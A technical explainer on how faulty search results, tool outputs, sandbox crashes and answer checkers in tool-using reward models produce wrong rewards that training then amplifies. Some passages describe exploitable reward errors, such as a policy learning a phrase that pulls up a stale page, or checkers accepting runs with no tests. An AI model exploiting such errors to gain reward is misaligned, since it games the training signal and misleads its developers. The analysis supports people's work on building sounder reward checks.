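# How wrong search results and tool outputs become wrong rewards

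## What is a tool-using reward model, and how can its tools fail?

Language models learn much of their later behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, something scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. If a second model produces the scores used for training, it is called a reward model. The simplest reward models map a question and an answer directly to a number. Others are judges, which are language models that reason in text about an answer before giving a verdict (a final decision or score). A judge is a reward model when its verdicts are used to train a policy, but judges also have uses outside training, such as grading a finished model.

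A tool-using judge can search the web, run code or query data before it gives a verdict, so it can check a claim instead of recalling it. But the verdict then depends on something outside the judge, which may be out of date, broken or misread. How this affects the policy is still largely unknown. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed work up to September 2026 on errors in automatic rewards. It found audits of verification in agentic settings, where systems work through many steps with tools, but no studies of training with it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related systems, such as search agents, coding agents and judges used only for evaluation.

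### Why memory is not enough

Suppose we ask a policy how old the current mayor of Velmora, an invented town, was on taking office. Ana Ruiz, born on 20 June 1971, became mayor on 3 March 2026, so the right answer is 54. The policy might plausibly answer 54, 61 (the age at which the previous mayor, Tomas Berg, took office), or 55 (2026 minus 1971, without accounting for Ruiz's June birthday).

A judge whose training data ends in 2025 has seen nothing about Mayor Ruiz. If it relies on memory, it will probably accept 61, which is also the policy's most likely mistake if the policy learned from similar data. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, trace the problem to reward models' reliance on fixed knowledge stored in their weights, which leaves them weak on current events, arithmetic and running code. To address this, they built Themis, an early tool-using reward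 model. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, add rare entities and specialised fields to the list of gaps, and point out that a judge can hold the relevant fact and still make something up. In either case, nothing in the verdict marks it as unreliable.

A judge can have all the facts it needs and still make mistakes in arithmetic or code. It may miscount the years between two dates because text is a poor medium for exact calculation, and when it reads a program line by line, it is predicting what the program would do. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge a Python interpreter for this reason. The judge never sees a reference answer, as is usual for judges of this kind, so it uses the tool's output in place of one. If that output is wrong, the judge grades against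 a wrong answer.

### One judgement, step by step

Xu and colleagues write the judging loop in a compact form. Let $x$ be the question together with the answer or answers under judgement, $J$ the judge and $I$ the interpreter. At step $k$ the judge produces some reasoning $r_k$ and some code $c_k$, the interpreter returns an output $o_k$, and all of it joins the running record $s_k$:

$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

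The sign $\oplus$ joins pieces of text end to end. After the last step, the judge gives its verdict based on $x$ and the whole record. The loop is the same if a search engine replaces $I$. The tool's output enters the record as plain text, with no weight or margin of error attached. Any discounting, meaning giving the output less weight because it is likely to be wrong, has to happen as the judge reads the record.

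The judge begins by reading the question and the answer and deciding what to check. No tool has run yet, so any mistake at this stage comes from the judge itself. For example, it might overlook the word "current" or check Ruiz's age today. The judge may also skip the check. In the design that Badshah and colleagues propose, the judge first gives a verdict from memory and searches only if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This saves searches, but if the judge's uncertainty about Berg is below the threshold, it won't search even when its verdict is wrong.

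Next the judge writes the tool call, which can also contain mistakes. If it searches for "Velmora mayor 2024", the date is wrong, and even a perfect search engine will return pages about Berg. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) classes a flawed query like this as a pre-retrieval failure. Some judges don't write queries. Badshah and colleagues' design sends the question itself to the search engine, so a vague question produces a vague search. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in tool-using agents, lists invented function names, wrongly named arguments, and arguments of the wrong type or value. A wrong function name usually produces an error message, but code that calculates an age by subtracting the two years and ignoring the birthday runs without one and returns the wrong answer, 55.

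*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), on faults in tool-using agents, separates loud failures, which an agent can read, from quiet ones, which it must infer. Loud failures include timeouts, missing tools, and calls rejected because a parameter was renamed. In a quiet failure, the call succeeds and returns a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content. *RITE* (2026), on shopping agents, defines a silent error in nearly the same way, as well-formed output that is wrong and raises no exception. *AgentCheck* (2026), on a workbench for testing agents, lists more quiet faults, including an outdated value, two tools that disagree, an answer to a different question, and an empty result with no error code. It also covers outputs in which an attacker has planted a false fact or a hidden instruction.

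In the Velmora example, a search that times out is a loud failure. A quiet failure is a search that returns the town's old website, which is still online and lists Berg as mayor. The stale page can easily rank above the current one, and Hu and colleagues use this situation as their example of a retrieval failure. A search could also return a page about a different Velmora, which would be irrelevant rather than stale. A judge that doesn't check carefully could take either page at face value.

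The software around a tool can hide a fault by reporting it as an ordinary result. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a related system, in which a policy learns to write programs that a verifier can prove correct. Each proof check has a time limit of 30 or 90 seconds, depending on the verifier. When the time runs out, the agent receives a verification failure instead of an error, so it can't tell a slow check from a bad program. Many such faults have nothing to do with the answer. *ClawGym II* (2026), on training agents in remote sandboxes, treats timeouts, lost connections and temporary platform errors as unavoidable and unrelated to the policy.

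Tools may also truncate their output, often on purpose. The search agents in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) see a 500-character preview of each result and at most 6,000 characters of any page they open. If Velmora's list of mayors is in date order, Ruiz comes last and may be cut off. To save space, Xu and colleagues keep only the last line of an interpreter's error output, which normally names the type of error but may not show which statement caused it. Parsing can also introduce errors. Suppose a program flattens the table of mayors into a line of text and puts Ruiz's first day in office next to Berg's date of birth. The calculation then gives 69, and the judge rejects every answer the policy offered.

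The judge now has to interpret the tool's output, and it can misread even a correct one. Suppose the code divides the number of days between the two dates by the length of a year and returns 54.7, which means Ruiz was 54. A judge that rounds the figure up will take 55 as confirmed.

Finally, the judge gives its verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. Xu and colleagues' judge, for example, puts its score between tags. Training uses only the score. A failed search or a conflict between two pages may be obvious in the record, but it can't be detected from the score unless the design allows abstention. Badshah and colleagues' design does, so their judge can decline to give a verdict when it is too uncertain.

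### Tool fault or reasoning error?

Here, a tool fault is any wrong, stale, irrelevant, missing or misread tool output that reaches the judge. A reasoning error is a wrong verdict that the judge reaches despite having correctly understood a correct output. For example, a judge makes a reasoning error if it establishes that the age is 54 and then rejects "fifty-four" because the characters differ. Badshah and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which a judge falls back on "false" when it finds no exact match.

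Misreadings can be classed as tool faults or model errors, and not everyone classifies them the same way. Badshah and colleagues count any wrong verdict as the judge's error if the judge had the relevant evidence, and Hu and colleagues also treat a misread table as a failure of the model. Grouping misreadings with tool faults makes sense when the question is how a false value gets into a reward, since reading 54.7 as 55 does the same damage as a calculator that returns 55. It makes less sense when the question is what to repair, because a better calculator would not prevent the misreading.

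Hu and colleagues built a practical test to tell these cases apart in models that answer questions, and it should also work for judges. They first rerun the model with only the evidence that contains the answer. If the model still fails, it is misinterpreting the evidence. If it succeeds, they restore the other pages from the original search and run it again. If it now fails, the other pages are distracting it. In the Velmora example, a distracted judge would find both the new page and the old website and believe the old website. There would still be a tool fault, because a stale page reached the judge, but a judge that compared the dates of the two pages would have avoided the error.

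### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept is a verdict that rewards a wrong answer, and a false reject is one that denies reward to a right answer. Statisticians would call them a false positive and a false negative. Write $r^*$ for the reward that the designer intends and $\tilde r$ for the reward that the judge gives, each either 0 or 1. Gupta and Joshi then define the two error rates as

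$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

The first rate is a share of the wrong answers, and the second is a share of the right ones. Neither rate means much without the other, because a judge that rejected every answer would have no false accepts.

A single tool fault can produce both errors at once. The table follows the three invented answers through several versions of the same judgement.

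| What happens | Answer 54 (right) | Answer 61 (wrong) | Answer 55 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh page, correct code, correct reading | accept | reject | reject |
| Stale page with Berg as mayor | false reject | false accept | reject |
| Search times out, judge treats the answer as unconfirmed | false reject | reject | reject |
| Search times out, judge falls back on memory of Berg | false reject | false accept | reject |
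| Code returns 54.7, judge rounds up | false reject | reject | false accept |

The same timeout leads to different errors depending on what the judge does next, so a count of timeouts would not show whether the rewards tend to be too high or too low. The stale page also leads the judge to reject 55, which is the right verdict for a bad reason, so tool faults and wrong verdicts have to be counted separately.

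### From the verdict to the policy

A common way to turn verdicts into training is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the trainer samples a group of $G$ answers from the policy; *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used 16. The reward model scores every answer in the group. Each answer $i$ then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

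$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the basic version, every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a single verdict on a final figure determines whether all the reasoning that led to it becomes more or less likely.

Suppose the policy gives four answers to the Velmora question: 54, 54, 55 and 61. Correct verdicts give rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two right answers get +1 each and the two wrong ones get −1 each. If the judge instead reads the stale page for all four, the rewards become 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so 61 gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training now pushes the policy towards the outdated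 answer and away from the correct one. The outdated answer also gets a larger boost than each correct answer did before, because a single success is further from the mean.

If a timeout leads the judge to reject all four answers, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains, the update depends on the spread of rewards within a group, however many of the answers were wrong. If the timeout affects only one of the two correct answers, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. After normalization, one correct answer gets +1.73 and the other, though identical, gets −0.58.

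In a one-off evaluation, a wrong verdict on one question in a thousand shifts the final score by a tenth of a percentage point. The evaluation doesn't change the model, and anyone who finds the mistake can correct the score. In training, the optimiser has already changed the policy by the time anyone checks, and the changed policy generates the next batch of answers. If the policy has become more likely to answer 61, the judge will reward that answer more often for as long as the old website stays at the top of the search results. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. Guo and colleagues warn that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

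How much a tool fault affects training depends on whether it recurs with some property of the question or the answer. A connection that drops at random favours no particular kind of answer, so over many groups it mostly weakens the signal. A stale page is a systematic tool error, because it comes up whenever the question concerns a recent change of mayor. The policy has no control over which questions it gets, though, so it can gain reward from this error only by giving the outdated answer when it gets such a question. An exploitable error, which is a systematic false accept whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it, is more worrying. For example, if the judge copies a phrase from the answer into its search query, and a certain phrase reliably brings up the old website, the policy could learn to write that phrase.

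## How do bad search results become wrong verdicts?

Searching makes judges more accurate overall. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. From memory, the judges gave the right verdict 44% to 78% of the time, depending on the judge, the questions and the model that wrote the answers. With search results, they were right 68% to 88% of the time. The other 12% to 32% of verdicts were still wrong, and if verdicts like these served as rewards, the errors would carry over into training.

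### What still goes wrong after a search

Badshah and colleagues sort the remaining errors into four classes. In off-topic retrieval, the question is ambiguous or incomplete, and the search misses the relevant pages. In the second class, insufficient evidence, the results are on the right subject but lack the fact needed to decide. In judge reasoning errors, the judge has the right evidence but reaches the wrong verdict. The fourth class, disagreement over the label, may not be the judge's fault. A separate model determines the correct verdict by comparing each answer with a reference answer, and it sometimes marks an answer wrong when the two mean nearly the same thing. The paper gives no counts for the classes, so we can't tell from it whether the search or the judge causes more errors.

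The same three researchers did publish counts for an earlier judge, SAGE, in a paper also called *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025). The judge searches three times. In each round it writes a query, summarises up to three results, and notes whether the summary supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. It uses the note to write the next query. After the third round, it has to choose between true and false. The researchers sorted 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the majority of three human graders by the cause of the disagreement.

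| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood question | 23% | Accepts 2022 as the original opening date of a hospital that opened in 1978 |
| Incomplete evidence | 15% | Rejects a right answer about an actor's martial arts titles because the results don't mention them |
| Reasoning error | 32% | Rejects Marconi as the first to communicate by wireless telegraphy after reading about earlier experiments |
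| Hallucination | 13% | Falls back on memory when the evidence is unclear, and invents a reason |
| Conflicting evidence | 7% | Rejects a right answer about the size of two bands because sources differ on one of them |

Misunderstood questions, incomplete evidence and conflicting sources account for 45 of the 100 cases, so bad queries and bad results seem to cause somewhat more wrong verdicts than bad reasoning does. These numbers are rough, because the shares add up to only 90% and one of the two datasets consists of deliberately ambiguous questions, which must inflate the first row. The paper's example of a hallucination also looks wrong. The question asks which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, the answer being judged is Sarah Michelle Gellar, and the search results correctly name Laurie Metcalf. SAGE correctly rejects Gellar, but the paper lists this as a false reject.

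### An old flag and an old label

One of the examples in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* involves a stale fact that is easy to miss, because the verdict is right. The question asks which North African country's flag is just the colour green. The answer under judgement is Chad, and the reference answer is Libya. Working from memory, the judge accepts Chad and even describes its flag as solid green. (It is blue, yellow and red.)

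The judge then searches and gets three snippets. One, from Wikipedia, states that the flag of the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya "consisted of a simple green field". The other two, from Facebook and Reddit, are off-topic. One is about the flags of Ireland and Ivory Coast, and the other is about the importance of green in Islam. The judge changes its verdict to false, on the grounds that Libya's flag "was a single green field".

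The past tense matters because Libya no longer uses the green flag it adopted in 1977. In August 2011, the council that was replacing Muammar Gaddafi's government brought back the 1951 flag, which is red, black and green with a white crescent and star. No North African country has a plain green flag today, so the right answer to the question as worded is "none".

Rejecting Chad is correct whichever Libyan flag the judge uses, so this verdict doesn't show whether the judge treated the snippet as describing a former flag. Verdicts on other answers would show this. The table lists the verdicts a judge would reach if it treated the snippet as describing the current flag.

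| Answer | Right today? | Verdict of a judge that misses the past tense | Matches the reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | no | reject | no |
| Libya | no | accept (a false accept) | yes |
| None | yes | reject (a false reject) | no |

The careless judge agrees with the reference answer on every row, so it would get full marks in an evaluation based on that reference. A careful judge would accept "none", which the evaluation would count as a mistake. Anyone who chose or trained judges using labels like this one would favour the careless judge. The damage depends on how many labels are out of date, which Badshah and colleagues don't measure.

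### Queries that contain the answer

In SAGE, the judge's first query comes from the question alone. Later queries draw on notes that discuss the answer being judged, so words from that answer can end up in the search. This seems to have happened with the hospital in the first table. The question asked when the Royal Liverpool Hospital opened before its redevelopment, and the answer being judged was 2022. SAGE's first search found the right year, 1978. Its second query was about the redevelopment and included "2022", and the results confirmed that the hospital reopened in 2022. SAGE then accepted the wrong answer.

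Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) report a similar case in *Retrieved but Not Read*, this time from a search assistant, a language model that looks things up to answer questions. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, they asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The assistant searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name, got 18 results and opened none of them. It then confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article from the site, although Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March. Checking a claim is very close to what a judge does, and here too the query included the name the assistant was supposed to check. A company's own website would pass most tests of reputation, so a judge that relied only on those tests would have made the same mistake.

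Queries can also be too vague. The best counts again come from search assistants. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic 288 simple questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, and allowed two searches for each. The models got 61% to 71% right. Two annotators then reviewed a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search and decided whether the query, the sources or the use of the evidence was to blame.

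Kale gives an example of each. When asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO", without a date, and named someone from a different period. When asked for the president of Mozambique in 1996, a model wrote a good query but relied on a 1975 newspaper article about an earlier president. When asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, a model found a list of host cities that included Paris in 2024 but answered Tokyo.

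For three of the four models, queries accounted for 39% to 45% of the sampled errors on the changed facts, sources for 40% to 48%, and use of the evidence for 11% to 16%. (The shares printed for the fourth model, GPT-5, add up to 107%.) On a separate set of 783 questions about older facts, queries were the largest cause for all four models, at 50% to 60%. The annotators assigned each error to the earliest failure that could explain it, so an error that began with a vague query counts only as a query failure, even if the model would also have misread a good page. The shares may therefore understate how often models misuse evidence.

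Another of Kale's tests suggests that the search was the weak point. A simple program sent each question to Google, and the same models summarised the titles and snippets of the top two results before answering. Accuracy on the changed facts rose to between 85% and 91%. The program differs from the built-in search tools in several ways, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered, but the models could clearly use good results when they had them.

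Judges may not have the same trouble with queries. Even in the 100 SAGE disagreements, Badshah and colleagues found that 72% of the 299 queries they reviewed were fully on topic and only 7% were off topic. Changing the search engine made more difference. They measured the judge's agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On the ambiguous questions, kappa was 0.91 with one search service, 0.85 with another and 0.70 with a third, though the judge and its instructions stayed the same. On the other dataset, the three were nearly level. A trainer who switched search providers could therefore alter the rewards without changing the reward model.

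### Snippets instead of pages

Both judges described above read only the title, snippet and address of each search result. A snippet is a few lines that the search engine picks out of the page, and it may leave out the date or the sentence that answers the question.

Walters and colleagues measured how often search assistants give outdated answers. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a warning on a drug label. For each of 223 of these facts, they gave seven model configurations the same ten search results, including a page with the current fact. The models could open pages or answer from the snippets. Their answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when they opened no page (87 of 1,366) and 1.3% of the time when they opened a page and cited it (8 of 632). The gap was much wider for open-weight models on sports facts, at 20.2% against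 2.1%.

These figures show an association, and part of it may come from differences between the models. Qwen3-8B, the least accurate of the seven on open questions, opened no page in 76% of its searches, while gpt-oss-120b opened none in fewer than 3%. A follow-up with 50 sports claims tests the cause more directly. When Google's Gemma 4 had to find the right page itself, it endorsed the outdated claim 14 times out of 50, and in all 14 cases it had opened no page. When the page was included in its prompt, it never endorsed the outdated claim. The same change reduced gpt-oss-20b's errors from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50.

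However, reading the page didn't always help. Qwen3-8B endorsed the old claim in 16 of 49 cases when it had to search, and still did so in 8 of 49 when given the page. To see why, Walters and colleagues estimated which answer the model favoured at each layer of its network, using prompts that stated a player's old club and then supplied a page naming the new one. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the page led the model to favour the new club in some earlier layers, but the old club overtook it in the last layers.

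This suggests that a judge that sees only snippets risks giving stale verdicts, but the rate could be higher or lower than 6.4%. The assistants chose when to skip a page, perhaps because the snippet looked sufficient. A snippet-only judge can't open the page, so it also has to judge the cases in which an assistant would have read on.

### Results that conflict or don't help

Sometimes every result is poor. For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 questions that tend to bring up bad search results. For some questions the results mix right and misleading answers, and for others they contain no right answer. The researchers favoured questions that the models of the time got wrong, so scores are much lower than they would be on ordinary questions, but comparing scores with and without search is still informative.

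DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, answered 22.4% of the questions correctly from memory. When the researchers added Google results to its prompt, its score fell to 11.0%. Accuracy fell most on facts that never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%. It also fell on slow-changing facts, from 24.3% to 9.9%, but rose slightly on fast-changing ones, from 6.2% to 7.8%. Bad results apparently led the model to reject correct answers it could give from memory. If a judge behaved like this, adding search could make its rewards worse on settled facts, where search is least necessary.

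Newer models did better. GPT-5 scored 37.8% without search and 63.8% with ChatGPT's built-in search, but only 43.2% on the hardest 111 questions even with search. The researchers tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions, so exposure to them may have raised its scores somewhat.

Pham and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that unhelpful results do more harm than conflicting ones. DeepSeek-R1 lost almost the same amount in both cases, 11.8 percentage points on questions with unhelpful results and 11.1 on questions with conflicting ones. GPT-4.1 gained from search in both cases, by 3.7 points with unhelpful results and 6.9 with conflicting ones. A safer conclusion is that search helps less when none of the results contains the answer.

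Good evidence didn't guarantee right answers to these questions either. When the researchers supplied only a document with the right answer, GPT-4.1 got 48.0% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 49.2%. Kale found that models rarely misuse good evidence, but each of Kale's questions needed only one simple lookup, while many of these require counting, reading a table or telling similar events apart. The share of a judge's errors that come from reasoning will probably depend on which kind of question its policy is answering.

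Conflicting search results can make a judge less certain, which at least signals a problem. Badshah and colleagues found that searching made one of their judges less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, depending on the dataset, most often when the results were only partly relevant or disagreed. There is no such signal when sources agree on something outdated. SAGE has no way to discount these sources, as its designers acknowledge, because it relies on agreement between sources and doesn't assess how credible each one is. It would therefore treat five copies of an old biography as five confirmations.

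More searching doesn't always help. SAGE's agreement with the human graders declined when its designers added a fourth round of searching, because redundant and irrelevant results accumulated. In a related test, Pham and colleagues put the right document first, followed by irrelevant ones. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 irrelevant documents to 3.9% with 30.

Kale also reports that search makes assistants overconfident, which would be worrying if it carried over to judges. But overconfidence can't fully explain the published calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With search, GPT-5 was right on 91% of the older questions, so its stated confidence can't have been more than 9 points too high on average, yet its calibration error was 17 points.

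### When the search finds nothing

A search may find no support for an answer because the answer is false, but also because the query was poor, few pages mention the fact, or the right page failed to load. An empty result should count more heavily against an answer when the search was likely to find support if the answer were true.

Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are true, $s$ the chance that a search finds support for a true answer, and $f$ the chance that it finds apparent support for a false one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is true when the search finds no support is

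$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose half of all answers are true and $f$ is 5%. For a well-documented fact with $s$ at 90%, an answer without support has about a 10% chance of being true, so rejecting it is reasonable. For an obscure fact with $s$ at 30%, the chance is about 42%, so rejecting it is not much better than a coin toss. If no page loads, $s$ and $f$ are both zero and the formula returns $\pi$, because the search gave the judge no information about the answer.

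The judge may be unable to tell which of these situations it is in. If a download fails, the judge may receive an empty page, and a summary of that page will contain no evidence, just like the summary of a thorough search that found nothing. Failed downloads can also bias the evidence that remains. In the Velmora example, suppose the town's current website blocks automated visitors and the old one doesn't. The judge then reads only the old page, which lists Tomas Berg as mayor, and finds no conflict.

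Current judges handle missing evidence in different ways. One entry in SAGE's table of errors concerns Donnie Yen's martial arts titles. The search results didn't mention the titles, and SAGE scored the answer as false. But SAGE's instructions also let it accept an answer on inconclusive evidence if its own knowledge supports the answer and it is confident. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* instructs its judges to use their best judgement. Both rules make the judge rely on its memory when the search fails, but its memory of recent or obscure facts is unreliable, which is why it needed to search.

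Scoring "not found" as false wrongly rejects true answers, mainly those about obscure or very recent things. A policy trained this way would learn to prefer well-documented claims. Scoring "not found" as true avoids those rejections but rewards any made-up claim that no page contradicts. This is probably worse, since most made-up claims have no page about them.

The choice also matters for longer answers. SAFE, a fact-checking system that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, splits a long answer into individual facts and searches Google for each one. If a system like this checks an answer with 20 facts, the search might support 16, contradict one and find nothing on three. If those three count as false, the answer scores 80%. If the system leaves them out, the answer scores 16 out of 17, or 94%, which is almost as high as the 95% it would score if they counted as true.

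A neutral score is harder to arrange when there is one verdict per answer. Half a mark can act as a full penalty or a full reward, because group-relative training divides by the spread of the group's rewards. In a group of four with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, the answer with half a mark gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had scored 0. If the other three answers had all scored 0, half a mark would have given it an advantage of +1.73, the same as a full mark.

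The trainer could instead leave the answer out of the group, so that it has no direct effect on the policy. This avoids rewarding or punishing an answer without evidence, but the policy then learns mostly from questions that are easy to look up. Walters and colleagues do something similar in their evaluation, where models may reply that they cannot verify a claim and such replies don't count towards accuracy. Evaluators can report the number of omitted answers next to the score, but in training these answers disappear from the update, and unless someone logs them, a broken search tool can look like a run of hard questions.

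## How do crashed runs and misread outputs become wrong verdicts?

The result of running a program passes through several pieces of software before it becomes a reward, and any of them can fail, even though running code should give a judge firmer evidence than a web search. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a paper on training a reasoning model, describes a typical chain. Software finds the code in the policy's answer by the markers around it, turns stored test cases into assertions (statements that raise an error if they are false), and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

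This is a fixed checker, because its tests are written before the policy answers and are the same for every answer to a question. A tool-using judge may instead write new tests for each answer, so its own code can also introduce errors. Most published error rates are for fixed checkers, so they don't measure how good a judge's own tests are.

### From test to reward

Suppose we ask a policy to write a function that takes a date of birth and a later date and returns the person's age. For Ana Ruiz's first day as mayor, a correct program returns 54, and a wrong one that only subtracts the years returns 55. In this invented setup, a run that doesn't finish scores 0, and a run that finishes scores 1 unless the software finds a failure message in the log. The table shows what happens to both programs when one thing goes wrong in the check.

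| Stage | What goes wrong | Right program | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test | The judge miscounts and expects 55 | false reject | false accept |
| Write the test | The only test uses a date after the birthday | accept | false accept |
| Start the sandbox | A library that the test needs is missing | false reject | reject |
| Run the test | The machine is overloaded and the run times out | false reject | reject |
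| Capture the output | The log ends before the failure message | accept | false accept |
| Parse the output | There were no tests to run, so there are no failures to find | accept | false accept |
| Assign the score | The judge's verdict is in the wrong format and counts as 0 | false reject | reject |

Faults that stop the run cause false rejects, and faults that hide a failure cause false accepts. Whether a run that executes no tests passes depends on details of the software. The Python test runner pytest ends with exit code 5 if it finds no tests, so a checker that requires code 0, the usual sign of success, will reject the answer. Python's built-in runner, unittest, returned 0 in the same situation before Python 3.12, so the same checker would have accepted any answer. pytest also returns 0 if it finds tests but skips all of them.

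*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports a similar gap in the audit's own software. A language model wrote new tests for coding tasks, and a gate ran each test on the known correct fix to discard any test that rejected it. Of 111 tests, 40 passed, 65 failed, three crashed and three never ran. The gate discarded only the failures, so the six that crashed or never ran went on to the next stage as if they had passed.

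Another fault in Rajan's audit affected the code under test. A patch is a set of edits to existing code. One script applied the edits that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway, without raising an error. None of the 25 patches that the audit had confirmed would apply in full this way, so the results were for partly edited programs that no one had submitted.

Even if the tests run perfectly, an error in reading the judge's verdict can produce a wrong reward. In some experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a language model reads a program and a test case and predicts, in a structured format, whether the program would pass. If the software can't parse the reply, it records "false", and if the request fails, the reward is 0. This judge doesn't run code, but a tool-using judge's verdict also has to be parsed, and the same rule would turn a formatting error into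 a false rejection.

### Why a zero doesn't explain a crash

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short reward function for code as a teaching skeleton. It returns 1.0 if pytest exits with code 0, and 0.0 if pytest exits with any other code or takes longer than three seconds. pytest has separate exit codes for a failed test, an internal error, a badly formed command and a run that finds no tests, but the function discards these distinctions and returns 0.0 for all of them.

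A crashed run should earn the policy a zero only if its answer is at fault, but the crash can also come from the judge's test code or from the machines and software that run the check. An import error, which Python raises when it can't load something, can have any of these causes. The policy may have left out the function we asked for, the judge's test may import the function under a name that isn't in the question, or the sandbox may lack a library. A timeout is just as ambiguous, because the program may loop forever, the test input may be far larger than the question allows, or the machine may be overloaded.

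The log may even be misleading about what caused a failure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with tests for each. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name. A correct fix that uses another name fails with an import error before any test runs. The error message is accurate, since the program has no function called `get_annotation`, but the fault is in the test.

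Infrastructure faults are easier to count because engineers can change the machines and keep everything else the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six sets of resource limits. With strict limits, 5.8% of tasks ended in an infrastructure error, in some cases because a brief spike in memory use killed the run. With no limits, 0.5% did.

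The 5.8% overstates the number of false rejects. When Anthropic allowed three times the specified resources, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1% but the success rate didn't change significantly, so most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With no limits, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under strict limits, but part of this gain came from approaches that needed the extra memory, not from repaired faults. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. These are evaluation results, and a training system with shorter programs or better machines could have much lower error rates.

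Infrastructure errors can also depend on what the model does. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a statistical model to data. Some models install a large set of data science libraries and run out of memory under tight limits before writing any of the solution. Others avoid the problem by implementing the mathematics with Python's standard library. The crash would be recorded as an infrastructure error, but it is a systematic tool error because it recurs with one approach. If these runs produced rewards, training would favour the leaner approach even if the designer had no preference between the two.

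Success rates can also depend on the sandbox. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports a higher success rate for code in its own sandbox than in Firejail, a common alternative. Sometimes infrastructure problems prevent a run altogether. According to Epoch AI, a research group, this is why OpenAI evaluated two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. As with a search that finds nothing, a trainer has to decide whether to count a crashed run as a failure or leave it out.

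### Fixed checkers for mathematics

Checkers for mathematical answers usually don't run the policy's code, but they have to extract an answer, parse it and compare it with a reference. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how often this goes wrong. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep their meaning, such as turning a fraction into a decimal or adding a full stop. A checker that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong, so no human has to judge the result. Xin also tested for false accepts with rewrites that changed the answer, for example by adding 1 to it.

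The audit covered four configurations of common checkers. Two used the math-verify library and differed in whether it looked for plain expressions or for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The third cleaned up both answers and compared the text. The fourth, a cascade, compared the text, then the numerical values, and finally the algebra, using the SymPy package.

| Checker | Accepted equivalent answers | Returned a verdict | Accepted answers off by one, reference of 10,000 or more |
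|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 0% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 0% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Text comparison | 95.2% | 100% | 0% |

Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's false rejects, and a full stop at the end of an answer could be enough to cause one. Hard mathematics caused few of the false rejects. The two math-verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so changing one setting could change many rewards.

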